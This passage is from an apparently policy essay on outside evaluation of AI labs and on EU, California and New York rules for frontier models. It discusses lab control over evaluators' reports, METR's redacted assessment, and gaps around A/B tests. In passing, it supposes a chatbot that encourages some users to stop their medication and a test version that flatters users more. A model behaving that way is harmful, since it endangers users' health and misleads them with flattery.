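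Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), published on October 13, reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside could carry information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risks.

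According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over evaluators' reports until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes only confidential details, and that it lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts.

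OpenAI's account is compatible with editorial independence if the cuts are limited to confidential details. Anthropic's right to approve new firms' reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, even as a temporary arrangement, because a new firm has the least bargaining power over its first report.

The first big test came three weeks later, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it made the cuts to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

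METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they wouldn't if a company had quietly edited the report. But they can't check METR's reasoning, and METR writes that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way. In its report on the February and March pilot, by contrast, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

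Anthropic's reason would be weaker for an audit of A/B tests. The dates of a test and its share of users would hardly help a competitor train a better model, although the results might, because they show what users like. An auditor could publish the dates, the shares and any safety failures, and give the commercial results only to the company's board and a regulator. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest publishing a shortened report and giving the complete one to those who oversee the company.

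Confidential access can also reduce the risk of leaks. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to strictly separated, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues write that some auditors could read the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, or that an AI system could summarize it for them. Neither method does much for a reporter who needs to know why two screenshots differ, unless the auditor is free to publish the answer.

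### What the EU, California and New York require

Three laws directly regulate developers of the most capable AI models. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law.

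| Subject | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Versions and changes | Up-to-date documentation for the regulator on request, and some for companies that build on the model | A public report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Close to SB 53 |
| Incidents | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
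| Outside evaluators | Required by the code for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Large developers must disclose how far they used them | Close to SB 53 |

None of the three requires a company to tell users which version answered them, announce an A/B test or keep a register of experiments. Facchini also reads the AI Act as setting no notice period for changes to a model that another company has used to build a high-risk system.

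The EU code comes closest. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each of the riskiest models. The report must include the system prompt and describe the versions on the market, including any differences in their safeguards against large-scale risks. It should therefore cover a test arm with a weaker filter for questions about biological weapons, but probably not one that flatters users more, because the code concentrates on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The public doesn't get the full report.

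The code also contains a version of the safe harbor. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models after release, and may not retaliate against them for testing or publishing if the evaluators follow certain rules. A company can't normally delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. The companies appear to have offered nothing nearly as firm in the talks Reuters described. But the code's safe harbor protects evaluators of the models, who may work entirely through the API and never see what ChatGPT's users get.

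SB 53's definition of deployment might exclude A/B tests. A company must publish its report when it deploys a model, but making a model available mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company could argue that users in a test arm are helping it evaluate the model. That argument seems weak when half a million people are using the product for their daily work, but the law doesn't specify when a test becomes a deployment. It also doesn't define "substantially modified", so a company could decide that an update like HH needed no report.

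The incident rules set a high threshold. California's focus on catastrophic risks, which the law defines as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encouraged one user in a hundred thousand to stop taking their medication would not normally qualify, however many people it harmed in separate incidents. The EU rules also cover less severe incidents, since a single death can be a serious incident. The company must then identify the model involved, and the AI Office could ask whether the person had been in an experiment.

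The AI Act has a register of experiments, but for products other than ordinary chatbots. When a company wants to test an unreleased high-risk system on people, for example one that ranks job applicants, Article 60 requires it to have a test plan approved by the authorities, register the test in an EU database under its own number, and finish within six months, a limit it can extend once. Participants must normally give informed consent. An ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system under the Act, and most A/B tests involve products already on sale, so the article doesn't apply to tests like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Lawmakers could require a similar database entry for chatbot tests without requiring consent and prior approval, which would be hard to manage for a company that starts new tests every day.
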